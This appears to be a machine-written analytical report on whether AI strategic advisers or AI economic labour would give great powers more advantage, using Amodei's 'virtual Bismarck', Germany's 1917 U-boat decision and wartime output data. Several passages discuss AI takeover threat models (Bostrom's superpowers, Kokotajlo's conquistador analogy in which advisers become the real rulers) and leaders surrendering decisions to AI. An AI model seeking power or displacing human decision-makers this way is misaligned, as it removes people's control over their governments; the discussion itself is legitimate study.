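# How AI advisers could affect strategic competition among great powers

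## What it means for an AI system to advise a great power

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the term "virtual Bismarck" for an AI system that advises a country on geopolitical strategy. Otto von Bismarck united the German states under Prussian leadership and was the first chancellor of the German Empire, from 1871 to 1890. Historians remember him above all for diplomacy that kept Germany's rivals from joining forces against it. An AI system in that role would help a government with diplomacy, military strategy, research and economic strategy, and Amodei expects powerful AI to make all of these substantially more effective.

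AI could also strengthen a state by doing work. Software that writes code, designs engines and runs supply offices for a fraction of a salary makes a country richer, and a richer country can afford more ships, more laboratories and more aid to its allies. It is an open question whether a state would gain more from AI that does its work or from AI that improves its leaders' choices, and the answer may well depend on whether a rivalry lasts two years or forty.

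Amodei discusses the AI adviser in a part of the essay about how governments or other powerful actors might use AI to seize power. He lists four tools. The first is fully autonomous weapons, which he says could include swarms of millions or billions of armed drones. The second is AI surveillance, which could be used to read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. The third is AI propaganda, which would work on each person individually over months or years. The fourth is the adviser, which he expects to improve the use of the other three and to find methods he has not thought of. He labels it "strategic decision-making", but he describes advice, and The Decoder's news summary, *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, lists it as strategic AI advisors. He would put guardrails around such advice rather than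 forbid it, because democracies could rightly use it to defend themselves.

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or together on one. A "virtual Bismarck" would therefore resemble a foreign ministry, a general staff and a planning bureau more than one shrewd man. The same copies could also switch from advising a cabinet to writing payroll software, so one model may serve as both adviser and worker.

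### Power, and what a state gets for it

A *great power* is a state strong enough to shape the world order and to resist any other single state. A *long contest* is a rivalry between great powers that lasts for decades, through peace and war, such as the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union. Length matters because a government in a long contest must repeatedly choose which allies to take on or drop, which weapons programmes to start, and which industries to fund or neglect. It makes most of these choices in peacetime.

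A state's *resources* are what it can draw on: output, population, technology, armed forces. Its *effectiveness* is how much of what it wants it gets from each unit of those resources. As a first approximation, then:

what a state achieves = resources × effectiveness

The formula is crude. A state's effectiveness depends on what its rivals do, and a state that lowers its goals will look more effective without having gained anything. Multiplying resources by effectiveness is still useful. A 10% increase in either is worth the same, and a state that achieves both gains slightly more than the sum of the two.

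An *economic tool* here is an AI system that a state uses as cheap, plentiful labour to raise its output, which adds to its resources. A *strategic adviser* is an AI system that tells leaders which aims, allies, threats and investments to choose, while people keep the decision. It first improves the state's effectiveness, though good advice about investment will also raise resources later. Not all current models of AI and national power make this distinction. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a preliminary model of strategic competition, treats AI as affecting national power through security capabilities and economic strength, and a better adviser could improve either. The model also allows for states that choose to rely on an ally's leading AI instead of building their own, so a government's adviser may be a foreign product.

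### Where advice stops

The line between advising and deciding is not sharp, since a president who signs every recommendation unread makes the decisions only formally. In *AI as Strategist*, Michael Mazarr (2026), a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, contrasts leaders who take guidance and ideas from AI but make most choices themselves with leaders who turn decisions over to it. He imagines how leaders could end up in the second group without choosing to. Rival states' AI systems trade dozens of moves a day, and leaders grow afraid to step in because events now move at machine speed. He also points to evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people faced with tiring and uncertain thinking hand their judgement to a model.

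An adviser can be influential without being a ruler. *AI as Strategist* (Gans 2025), a mathematical model of strategy inside organisations, distinguishes two ways of getting a strategy carried out: control, which rests on formal authority, and influence, which works because other people find the strategy credible. Gans assumes that AI does best where data are rich and struggles to convince people where a choice depends on judgement. On those assumptions, AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest, since people will follow it anyway. Decisions about war and alliances mostly involve thin data and much judgement, so an AI adviser to a head of state may find it hardest to be believed on the matters that count most.

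People in and around governments draw a similar line. *Использование искусственного интеллекта при принятии стратегических решений* (2026) ("The use of artificial intelligence in making strategic decisions"), a report carried by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, recommends using AI to pick up weak signals, build and compare scenarios, and test the assumptions behind a plan. It holds that AI cannot yet decide matters of escalation, the use of force, irreversible steps or legal responsibility, though "yet" leaves open the possibility that it later could.

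Commanding weapons is easier to tell apart from advising. The drone swarm Amodei describes would carry out a campaign, with AI steering each drone and a more powerful AI coordinating them across the world. It would make decisions in seconds, in a war already under way, and a state with the best autonomous weapons could still be fighting the wrong enemy. An adviser's most valuable recommendation might be to stay out of that war or, ten years earlier, to settle the dispute behind it.

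In the most modest advisory role, AI systems process documents and data, as much of the AI now in defence ministries does. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017, began by using computer vision to recognise objects in drone video, so that analysts would receive selected signals instead of the whole stream. According to RIA Novosti, the analytical platforms of the American company Palantir similarly combine scattered data, while experts still interpret the result and choose the strategy.

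*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) describes GIPFEL-I, a system that does both kinds of work. It can do the skilled clerical work of cross-referencing 336 military doctrine documents and flagging contradictions among them, with 91 percent precision (about nine in ten of the contradictions it flags are real). It can also take a set of objectives, threat assessments and resource limits and draft a strategic plan of 20 to 50 pages, with phased timelines and force allocations. Drafting such a plan comes close to strategic advice, but the users have already supplied the hardest parts, the objectives and the threat assessments. Gans builds on the economist Eric Van den Steen's theory that a strategy is the small set of choices that guide all the others. A strategic adviser in the full sense helps with those choices.

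### An older distinction

The distinction between strategic and productive skill predates today's language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed strategizing and economic productivity as two of six "cognitive superpowers". The others were intelligence amplification, social manipulation, hacking and technology research.

Three of the skills Bostrom lists are relevant here: strategizing, social manipulation and economic productivity. Strategizing covers the planning, forecasting, prioritizing and analysis that make a distant goal more likely to be achieved, including against intelligent opposition. Social manipulation covers modelling people and their psychology, manipulating them, and persuading them through rhetoric. Bostrom says it could be used to get states and organisations to adopt a course of action, which, when done honestly, is roughly what diplomacy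 is. Economic productivity covers the skills behind paid intellectual work, which generates wealth that can buy influence, services and hardware. *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) paraphrases much of the same list when describing what a superintelligence might do well. A strategic adviser would need strategizing and at least the ability to model people, while an economic tool needs economic productivity.

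Bostrom, however, describes an AI system that uses these abilities to pursue its own goals, perhaps against everyone, whereas a strategic adviser serves a government that still makes the decisions. His definitions carry over to advisers more safely than his conclusions do, for two reasons.

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains that he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI adviser could be better than any living diplomat and still fall far short of that if three other governments had advisers nearly as good. Skill and power also may not rise together. The guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom likens the gap between a supercomputer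 and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks what follows if it is more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Amodei also uses a comparison with mice, in arguing that a country without comparable AI would be outsmarted at every turn by a rival whose military owned the whole "country of geniuses".

The abilities may also be hard to separate in practice. Bostrom argued that an AI system strong in one of them might use it to acquire others, for instance by devising a plan for its own improvement. Similarly, a state can use its wealth to buy better advisers, and use good advice about where to invest to become wealthier. Comparing the two uses therefore means asking which one a state would be worse off without.

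### One budget, two kinds of help

A hypothetical state spends 300 billion dollars a year on its rivalry with another power, split equally among a fleet to fight over a distant island, research into new technology, and support for allies.

Suppose first that the state gets a million AI workers. Each costs 10,000 dollars a year to run and does design, programming or office work that would cost 100,000 dollars a year from a person. The state spends 10 billion dollars of its 300 billion dollar budget on work worth 100 billion, and the other 290 billion buys what it did before. The whole budget now buys what would have cost 390 billion dollars, a gain of 30 percent. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the three programmes can use that much desk work, when they also need steel and sailors, which cost as much as before. The state also does more of what it was already doing, so if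 the fleet was a mistake, the extra work makes that mistake larger.

Suppose the state has one excellent adviser instead of the workers. The adviser concludes that the rival does not intend to fight for the island, and that a dollar spent on the fleet buys ten cents' worth of security, compared with a dollar's worth if spent on research or allies. The state has therefore been getting $210 billion worth of security for its $300 billion. If leaders move the fleet's $100 billion to research and allies, and returns there do not fall, the state gets $300 billion worth, a gain of about 43 percent.

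Whether the adviser or the workers add more depends on how much money the original plan gave the poor programme. If that had been only 30 billion dollars, the adviser would have added about 10 percent, and the workers would have added far more. The two add the same amount when the poor programme gets roughly 77 billion dollars, a little over a quarter of the budget. Nobody knows how much any real great power misallocates, especially while the competition is under way.

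The sum leaves out two effects of advice that favour the adviser, or at least make it matter more. First, advice can change the other side's resources. If a threat is about to push a neutral country with 100 billion dollars to spend into siding with the rival, advice to drop the threat spares the state a large new opponent at no cost. Second, advice can do harm on the same scale. If the fleet was the only thing deterring an attack, the state has paid for advice that invites one, whereas a million idle AI workers waste only 10 billion dollars.

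But this assumes a fixed budget, which is false over decades and leaves out most of what an economic tool does. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might make sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year possible. An economy growing at 10 percent a year is almost seven times its original size after twenty years, compared with one and a half times at 2 percent. If only one side grows that fast, the other can't make up the difference by reallocating 300 billion dollars.

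### Three positions

One view is that great powers waste so much on wrong aims, needless enemies and bad investments that making better choices for decades, with an AI adviser's help, would be worth more than extra output. The opposing view is that resources decide long contests, and that AI will raise output by far more than it can improve decisions. A third view is that the adviser gives no one a lasting lead, because rivals will soon have advisers about as good and will copy or counter whatever the first one recommends. Amodei takes a similar position in his essay, arguing that defence against AI-enabled power comes down to "a balance of power in powerful AI". He also raises the main worry about this position, which is that the balance may never form, since each generation of AI helps to build the next and the leader could pull away.

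The disagreement depends on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. Past rivalries may show how often skilful statecraft beat greater wealth, and whether states kept that skill after the statesman was gone. Leaders make some mistakes because a rival is hiding its strength or intentions, and it is unclear how much of this better reasoning could uncover. Allies respond both to what a state does and to how strong it has become, so clever diplomacy might attract friends or frighten them off. It also matters whether AI judgement about world politics is any good so far, and whether a president or a general secretary would take excellent advice.

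## The case that strategic advice would matter most

The view that better choices are worth more than extra output rests on four premises. First, what a state achieves depends on both how many resources it has and how well it uses them. Second, states often use their resources badly. Third, advice is cheap and can improve how a state uses everything it owns. Fourth, a few choices, such as which war to enter or which country to take as an ally, can outweigh years of economic growth. If all four hold, a government in a decades-long contest would lose more by doing without a good AI adviser than by doing without AI workers.

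### Sixty units against a hundred

A state with 100 units of resources and an effectiveness of 0.5 achieves half of what those resources could bring, or 50. A rival with only 60 units but an effectiveness of 0.9 achieves more, 54. At an effectiveness of 0.5, the rival would achieve 30 and would need 80 percent more resources to reach 54.

The result depends heavily on how much waste an adviser can prevent. The smaller state overtakes the larger one only when its effectiveness passes 0.83, so if it starts from 0.5, it has to recover two-thirds of what it wastes. Some of that waste comes from corrupt contractors, poorly trained crews and bad luck, which better decisions by leaders may hardly reduce. If bad decisions cause half of the waste, even perfect advice raises the state's effectiveness only to 0.75, so it achieves 45 and stays behind.

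Effectiveness also cannot exceed 1, whereas resources can keep growing. A state at 0.5 can at most double its achievements by using its resources better, and a state at 0.9 can add only about 11 percent. The case for advice therefore depends on great powers being well below 1. That is hard to check, because historians have to infer a state's effectiveness from outcomes, which also depend on luck and the rival's mistakes.

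### "The China argument"

Some people doubt that skill could ever make up for a very large shortage of resources, because they think nobody can dominate the world without more power than everyone else combined. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo 2020) argues against this reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of AI, later called one version of it "the China argument": China is far more capable than the most capable human being, yet it cannot take over the world, so an AI system would need to be far more capable than any human being to do it. He was writing about AI systems that seize power for themselves, but the same reasoning would count against a state that hopes to win through good advice.

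Kokotajlo's counterexamples are the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s, in which a few hundred to about a thousand men defeated far larger and richer opponents. He thinks the invaders had better technology and were more cunning, but not hugely so. To separate the effects of technology and cunning, he imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly and leaving. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. This is an intuition, and a reader who thinks steel and horses mattered more could reasonably disagree.

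In a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo also explains how a weak force could win. He describes conquest as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey. The conqueror doesn't have to beat everyone at once, since each victory brings allies for the next fight. Suppose a power with 30 units of resources faces seven rivals with 10 each, or 70 in total. If it fights them one at a time, and each victory leaves it 5 units stronger after its losses, then after three wars it has 45 units and the four remaining rivals have 40.

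This calculation holds only if the other rivals don't intervene while the first three fall. Keeping them from intervening takes diplomacy, and a good adviser might help most there. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one reader asked why nobody has ever ruled the whole world if conquering one region makes the next easier. Part of the answer was that distance and language make large empires harder to hold.

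Kokotajlo seems right that a would-be conqueror doesn't always need more than everyone else combined, but the case for advice requires a stronger conclusion. Three spectacular successes can't establish how often skill beats resources, and Kokotajlo himself says they prove nothing about AI. He does suggest that a future struggle might be between humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers", although in his version the advisers end up as the real rulers. However, great powers rarely try to conquer the world, and a state that only wants to protect a neighbour or keep a sea route open needs much less.

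### How much governments waste

Whether states are far enough below the ceiling depends partly on how well ordinary government works. In a July 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of a world with superhuman AI, described a pattern in policy failures. He thinks one can trace how they would have gone far better if the people involved had had unbiased estimates of how the world works at every step.

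Shulman's main example is the Covid-19 pandemic. He puts the damage at more than 10 trillion dollars, and argues that the yearly risk of a pandemic had already justified spending tens of billions of dollars a year, or even 100 billion, on prevention. When the virus arrived, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own test and stopped others from testing. European governments haggled over vaccine prices and, by his estimate, lost 10 or 100 dollars for every dollar they saved. More money would not necessarily have prevented these mistakes. Shulman is judging them in hindsight, but he says that people who understood vaccines well were already more likely to believe that they could be developed much faster than before.

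He expects AI to make a particularly large difference in fields that now rely on subjective judgement, including foreign affairs and assessing other leaders' intentions. AI answers in these fields might never be very accurate, but they could still be far better than what leaders have now. When the evidence supports a 70 percent chance, people treat the conclusion as certain if they like it and impossible if they don't, so even an adviser that just kept to 70 percent would be useful.

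The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested to Shulman that many social questions can't be answered without experiments that nobody can run. Shulman answered that some people forecast such things better than others, so skill must play a part. He conceded, though, that an AI system can learn Go from millions of separate games but has only one history of the world economy to learn from. There is also only one history of wars between great powers, so this limit matters a great deal for grand strategy.

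Advice costs little compared with the resources it guides. An analysis of whether to build submarines costs about as much for a navy of ten ships as for a navy of three hundred, and the same adviser can analyze tariffs or alliances the next day. But advice is worth most to the states with the most resources. Suppose a state's power equals its resources multiplied by the quality of its strategy. Raising that quality from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 10 units of power for a state with 100 units of resources and only 2 for a state with 20. A small power narrows the gap with a large one only if it gets better advice or makes better use of it.

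Following advice can also be hard, since a government may have to close shipyards or offend an old ally. Shulman thinks AI would help here too, because leaders rarely have enough trusted experts to get a decision carried out by the bureaucracy, and AI could fill that gap. But that help is a form of labour, so in this report it belongs with the economic tool. Shulman makes a strong case that governments waste a lot, but he does not argue that better advice will matter more than higher output, and he expects AI to speed up economic change enormously as well.

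### Germany's decision of January 1917

It is easiest to judge the premise that a few choices can outweigh years of growth by looking at a real decision. John Allen Gay's *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (2026) collects documents on one that helped decide the First World War. At the end of 1916 Germany was holding on the battlefield, but its enemies had more people, wealth and resources, and a British naval blockade was reducing its supplies of food and fuel. German admirals wanted to respond with unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships around the British Isles without warning, including those from neutral countries. Hundreds of Americans had already died in German submarine attacks, and everyone involved knew the campaign might bring the United States into the war.

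Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), the chief of the Admiralty Staff, made the navy's case in a memorandum of 22 December 1916 to Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, the head of the army. *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, Holger Herwig's history of the campaign, says that Holtzendorff took sixteen months over it and had the help of what amounted to a think tank. Its principal authors included an economics professor and two grain merchants, and the staff drew on British newspapers, parliamentary records and *Lloyd's Register* of shipping.

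Holtzendorff began with how much shipping Britain had and worked out how much it could lose:

| Step in the calculation | Million gross tons |
|---|---|
| British merchant fleet | 20 |
| In military use, in coastal trade, under repair or serving allies | 12.1 |
| Left to supply Britain, at most | about 8 |
| British ships that actually docked, according to port statistics | 6.75 |
| Ships of other countries at war with Germany | 0.9 |
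| Neutral ships | 3 |
| Total supplying Britain, as Holtzendorff gave it | 10.75 |
| Sinkings over five months, at 0.6 a month | 3 |
| Neutral ships too frightened to sail (two-fifths of 3) | 1.2 |
| Total loss | 4.2, or 39 percent |

(The three parts of the total add up to 10.65, but the error is minor.) A restricted campaign would sink about 400,000 tons a month and reduce Britain's shipping trade by only about 18 percent, which he thought was too little to force a peace.

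He then argued that the loss of ships would force Britain to sue for peace within five months, before the harvest of 1917. Harvests had been poor around the world, so Britain would have to fetch grain from as far away as Australia, which would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping. Its mines would run short of Scandinavian timber. He also thought the British government lacked the authority to impose rationing and the people lacked the discipline to bear it.

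Holtzendorff wrote that Germany should take every step to avoid war with the United States, but he was willing to accept that war in order to win. He reasoned that American troops could not cross the Atlantic in large numbers without ships, and that American money could not substitute for ships. He even expected Washington to support the peace that he thought Britain would soon request.

Germany's leaders approved unrestricted submarine warfare at Pless on 9 January 1917, and it began on 1 February. President Woodrow Wilson broke off diplomatic relations two days later, and the United States entered the war on 6 April.

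The submarines did what Holtzendorff had promised. According to Herwig, they sank an average of 629,862 tons a month for four months and 506,069 tons a month for the next two, or about 3 million tons in the first five months. But Britain did not sue for peace. Its government made farmers plough up grassland, and bakers stretched wheat with other flours, which saved about thirteen weeks' supply. Merchant ships began to sail in convoys, which Holtzendorff had dismissed as easy targets. Of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy, 393 were lost.

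He was right, too, that the Americans would be slow. Only 225,000 of their soldiers had reached France by the end of 1917. But by the following summer half a million were at the front and 10,000 more were arriving every day. Holtzendorff had planned for the crews of German ships stuck in American ports to wreck them. Instead, eighteen large German ships carried nearly half of the 962,000 soldiers the US Navy escorted to France. By the autumn Germany was asking for an armistice.

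### What a better adviser could have seen

Holtzendorff's experts could have found several of their errors by checking published figures. They treated the 1916 American wheat crop of 640 million bushels as normal, when the usual crop was about 900 million. They overlooked how little of its land Britain was farming. Herwig gives 43 acres of wheat per thousand people, against 308 in Germany, so Britain had plenty of room to grow more. They also counted total tonnage, although the cargo was what mattered. Four ships a day could carry all the grain Britain needed, and the government could let those ships go first. An adviser that repeatedly raised the question of how Britain would respond might have caught all of these errors.

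Other errors were harder to spot. In April 1917 Admiral John Jellicoe, the head of the British navy, told an American colleague that the Germans would win unless the losses stopped, and that he could see no way to stop them. An adviser would have needed better foresight than the naval leaders on both sides to reject Holtzendorff's forecast with confidence. But it could have rejected the campaign just by doubting the five-month timeline and taking American entry seriously.

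An AI adviser might also have given bad advice if the admirals had asked it the wrong question. A German study in 1914 had estimated that such a campaign needed at least 222 submarines. Germany had 111 when the campaign began, and on average only 32 were on patrol around Britain and in the Atlantic during 1917. The navy had ordered no submarines for eight months in 1915 and 1916. An adviser that took the aim as given would have recommended building more submarines, and would have helped the navy carry out a plan that was bringing the United States into the war.

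This case also fits the view that resources decide long contests. Germany gambled because it was short of resources. American credit helped Britain keep fighting, and American entry mattered because the United States was so large and rich.

The premise still holds, though, because the decision at Pless put those American resources on the Allied side. No increase in output that Germany could have managed by 1918 would have helped it as much as keeping the United States out of the war.

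Russia's monarchy collapsed within two months of the campaign's start, so if Germany had waited, it would have faced a weaker coalition. Gay points out that German leaders could not have foreseen the collapse. Germany might still have lost, since the United States might have joined later anyway and a long war of attrition favoured the other side.

### When a blunder serves somebody's interests

The main objection to the case for advice is that Germany already had good advice. The Spectator (1917) reported on a secret memorandum that Karl Helfferich, a senior minister, wrote in February 1916. Helfferich argued that the navy had not proved its case, and warned that a new submarine campaign would probably force America into the war, which could hurt Germany more than the campaign could hurt England. He criticised the navy's figures three more times that year, and the sociologist Max Weber also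 lobbied against the campaign, but the leadership went ahead with it.

Politics explains much of this. The navy's expensive battle fleet had sat idle for most of the war, and the admirals needed results to justify its cost. A German parliamentary committee later investigated the decision, and Gay reprints its 1920 report. The committee found that on 8 January, the day before the meeting at Pless, the military leaders had agreed to go ahead unconditionally. They had also agreed to seek a new chancellor if Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg refused to cooperate, but he offered no opposition.

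The committee also found that Germany had encouraged Wilson to mediate a peace, and that the submarine decision wrecked the attempt. When Wilson renewed his offer on 26 January, some submarines had already sailed, and officials told the chancellor that it was technically impossible to call them back. The committee doubted this, but concluded that by then nobody in Germany had the power to stop the campaign. A better forecast would not have given anyone that power. The admirals could also have used an AI adviser to write a more persuasive memorandum.

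One reply is that the admirals needed a forecast to advance their interests. Herwig writes that Bethmann Hollweg endorsed the campaign mainly because of Holtzendorff's statistics, and that even its fiercest opponents argued over the navy's numbers instead of asking a different question. A credible estimate that Britain could hold out for two years would have given the chancellor a reason to resist, and perhaps to resign. It would probably have had less effect on Hindenburg, who had made up his mind.

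Shulman replies, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, that leaders usually need results to stay in power, so an AI adviser can explain how a problem threatens their hold on it. He imagines one telling President Trump in 2020 which delays in the vaccine programme were hurting his chances of re-election. Honest advice would also protect lower-ranking officials, who often choose whatever is least likely to get them blamed. If everyone knows what a trusted AI system recommended, following the advice is safer for them than ignoring it.

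Voters can more easily punish a leader for ignoring AI advice on vaccines than on war plans, because governments keep war plans secret. A cabinet that shares one trusted AI adviser might put some of the same pressure on the leader. Shulman also warns that a regime that uses AI to strengthen loyalty may end up with leaders who believe its propaganda, and who would then choose advisers that agree with them.

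So advice can recover the waste that comes from honest error, and some of the waste that comes from interests that depend on a mistaken forecast. In the example of 60 units against 100, the smaller state had to recover two-thirds of its waste to get ahead. If more than a third of that waste comes from people like the German admirals, who would have pressed on whatever the forecast, the state would stay behind even with an excellent adviser.

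## The case that economic output would matter most

Holtzendorff's submarines failed to starve Britain partly because Britain was rich. The economic historian Mark Harrison explains in *Why the Rich Won* (2004) that British farm workers were productive, so when the government paid more for food, farmers grew more. The Russian, Austrian and German governments tried to buy food cheaply, so peasants kept it. Factories in those countries had switched to making weapons, so peasants who sold grain could buy little cloth or metalware with the money. As a result, towns went hungry even though the countries still had enough food.

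People who think resources decide long contests argue that a rich state can survive decisions that would ruin a poor one, and that given enough time it outproduces a rival with better generals and shrewder ministers. On that view, AI workers would be worth more to a great power than an AI adviser.

The best-known history making this case is Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers five centuries. Kennedy argued that the side with the larger productive base usually wins long wars between great powers. He also argued that military standing lags behind a state's share of world output, so a declining power can look strong for decades. He did not think wealth alone decided outcomes. His term "imperial overstretch" describes a state with more commitments abroad than its economy can support, a mistake an adviser could warn against. But the damage he describes is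 economic, since military spending crowds out the investment that future strength depends on.

### Output in two world wars

In 1942 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had 2.1 times the output of Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan, according to Harrison, who values every economy at its 1938 level. Over the whole war the Allies fielded 1.4 times as many soldiers, but they built 2.6 times as many combat aircraft and 4.3 times as many tanks and self-propelled guns.

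The ratio also changed during the war. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, put it at 2 to 1 in 1941, the worst year for the Allies, and 3.3 to 1 in 1944. These yearly figures are approximate. In *Economics of WW2*, a web page with the underlying data, Harrison warns of a spreadsheet error in the published Soviet numbers.

Harrison does not credit the Allies with better armies, since British and American troops often lost when they met Axis troops on equal terms. Until late 1941, surprise, speed and skill brought Germany and Japan enormous gains against richer opponents. German and Japanese leaders had planned for short wars because they knew they might lose long ones. Output began to decide the war only after those plans had failed, so Harrison's evidence is about long contests, and we can infer little from it about a crisis that lasts a month.

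Wealth also made mistakes less damaging. In June 1917 Karl Helfferich, the minister who had argued against the submarine campaign, complained that Germany was full of half-finished factories with no coal or workers. In March 1942 US Army officers warned of almost the same problem: idle plants, tanks without guns and planes without bomb sights. The waste helped to wreck Germany's war economy but did little harm to the United States, whose booming economy supplied armies across two oceans. An adviser might have prevented the waste in both countries, but only Germany badly needed that help.

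Harrison's statistics are weaker on how income affected wartime output. Across twenty cases in the two wars, prewar income per head explains about three-fifths of the variation in how far a country's output rose or fell. But income no longer has a significant effect when Harrison also accounts for distance from the fighting, because the richest countries were often hard to invade. The evidence is better for how quickly governments moved money into the war, where income still matters after he accounts for distance and the Soviet command economy.

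The Soviet Union is the main exception. Its income per head was about 40 percent of Germany's, and precedent suggested that its economy would collapse in 1942. It held together largely because Stalin had forced the peasants onto collective farms, which let the state take their food and feed soldiers and war workers first. The policy was a disaster for the peacetime economy, but it let the country sustain a war effort typical of much richer ones. So a political choice could make up for a large gap in income, although American aid and the country's size also helped.

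### Total output and output per head

Total output can be a poor guide to a country's strength. China's economy was larger than Britain's when the First Opium War began in 1839, but China lost. Most of its output went to feeding its own people. In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that measures such as population and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) mislead for this reason, and that analysts should subtract a country's liabilities from its assets. He uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a rough proxy for the result.

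Beckley tested this measure on two centuries of rivalries, wars and disputes, and it predicted winners better than GDP alone or the standard index of military and industrial capabilities. In earlier work, reported in The Wilson Quarterly (2010), he studied 381 battles since 1900 and found that income per head was the best single predictor of who won. In previous studies, the size of armies, budgets and stockpiles had predicted the winner no better than chance.

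Harrison's figures for the main powers show what difference the measure makes. The last column simplifies by treating each alliance as one country.

| Allied advantage over the opposing powers | GDP | GDP per head | GDP × GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1914 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| November 1918 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 1938 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

For 1918, the measure shows a much more decisive Allied advantage than GDP does, because the rich United States had replaced poor Russia. For 1938, it puts Britain and France level with Germany, Italy and Japan, yet France fell within six weeks of the German attack in 1940. It also underrates the Soviet Union, giving it only 40 percent of Germany's strength even though the two economies were about the same size. The Soviet army did most of the fighting that destroyed the German army.

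### Inventing a technology and spreading it

If economic output matters most, a great power needs AI in its hospitals, warehouses and machine shops more than it needs the best AI laboratory. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can improve almost every industry but take decades to spread. Many other accounts of rising powers focus on who invents a new technology and dominates the new industry.

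In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook the other powers. In Ding's account, it did so because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its whole manufacturing sector and trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to use them. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, but American businesses used computers more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States.

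The Council on Foreign Relations expects that the United States and China will not necessarily gain the most economically from AI, even though they lead in frontier models. It expects a country's labour market, public finances and readiness for change to matter as much as leading in frontier models.

Ding's argument strengthens the case for output but also implies that the effect would be slow, because an economic tool has to reach millions of workplaces before it changes the balance of power. An adviser has to reach only one cabinet, so a state could have a first-rate adviser within months of building the model and then wait twenty years for the model to transform its economy.

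### What growth rates do over 25 years

How long an adviser gives a state a bigger advantage than faster growth would depends on how much AI speeds up growth. Suppose two states start with equal output, and one gets an adviser that raises its effectiveness by a quarter, say from 0.5 to 0.625. The table shows how large a lead a state would gain from faster growth instead, and how long that lead would take to match the adviser's.

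| Yearly growth, leader and rival | Output ratio after 3 years | After 10 years | After 25 years | Years to match the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 2% | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 23 |
| 5.8% and 2% | 1.12 | 1.44 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 10% and 2% | 1.25 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 3 |
| 20% and 2% | 1.6 | 5.1 | 58 | 1.4 |

The adviser's 25 percent advantage is worth more than a one-point advantage in annual growth for almost a generation. The adviser compares even better when measured by the average lead over the whole period, because its advantage arrives at once and growth builds up slowly. By that measure, one extra point of growth takes about 44 years to catch up, while growing at 10 percent against a rival's 2 percent takes less than six.

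The 10 and 20 percent rows are the two ends of Amodei's estimate of growth with powerful AI. China's economy grew by almost 10 percent a year for about three decades after 1978, and this growth did more than any diplomatic success to make it a rival to the United States. But China was catching up, and could copy methods that richer countries already used. No country at the technological frontier has grown that fast for decades.

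The 5.8 percent row adds a more cautious estimate of AI's effect to ordinary growth of 2 percent. The estimate comes from a RAND simulation of 2025 to 2045. It suggests that embracing AI agents, which can act on their own, could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Official American forecasts mostly concern weaker systems. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, but it analyses narrower AI instead.

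Physical shortages could also slow growth. *AI Sovereignty* models chips, electricity, water and skilled workers as separate limits, each with its own delay, so a country with plenty of chips can still stall for lack of electricity. Rivals can attack these supplies as well, and Iran has already used drones against data centres.

Beckley's measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, makes growth count for more. It equals GDP squared divided by population, so if two countries have equal populations, one with 1.28 times the other's output has 1.6 times the power, and one with 6.6 times the output has almost 44 times the power. AI workers would raise both GDP and GDP per head, because they add output without adding to the population. However, high income per head probably predicted victory because it usually came with schools, competent officials and varied industry. A country that grew rich by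 renting out data centres might have the income without these strengths, as some oil states do.

If one state's economy grows at 10 percent a year and another's at 2 percent, the first state's relative output doubles in just over nine years. Perfect advice could at most double the effectiveness of a state that starts at 0.5, while faster growth would keep widening the lead. This is the best argument that output would matter most, but it depends on a large and lasting difference in growth. If both states grow at 10 percent, neither gains on the other.

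### When a lead feeds itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma (2026) models whether the difference would last. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening through ordinary economic feedback until the follower can no longer restore the balance. It resembles what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all the others, but it can grow from a modest head start.

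The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI and profits that pay for more hardware. Imitation and delays in moving capital counteract this feedback.

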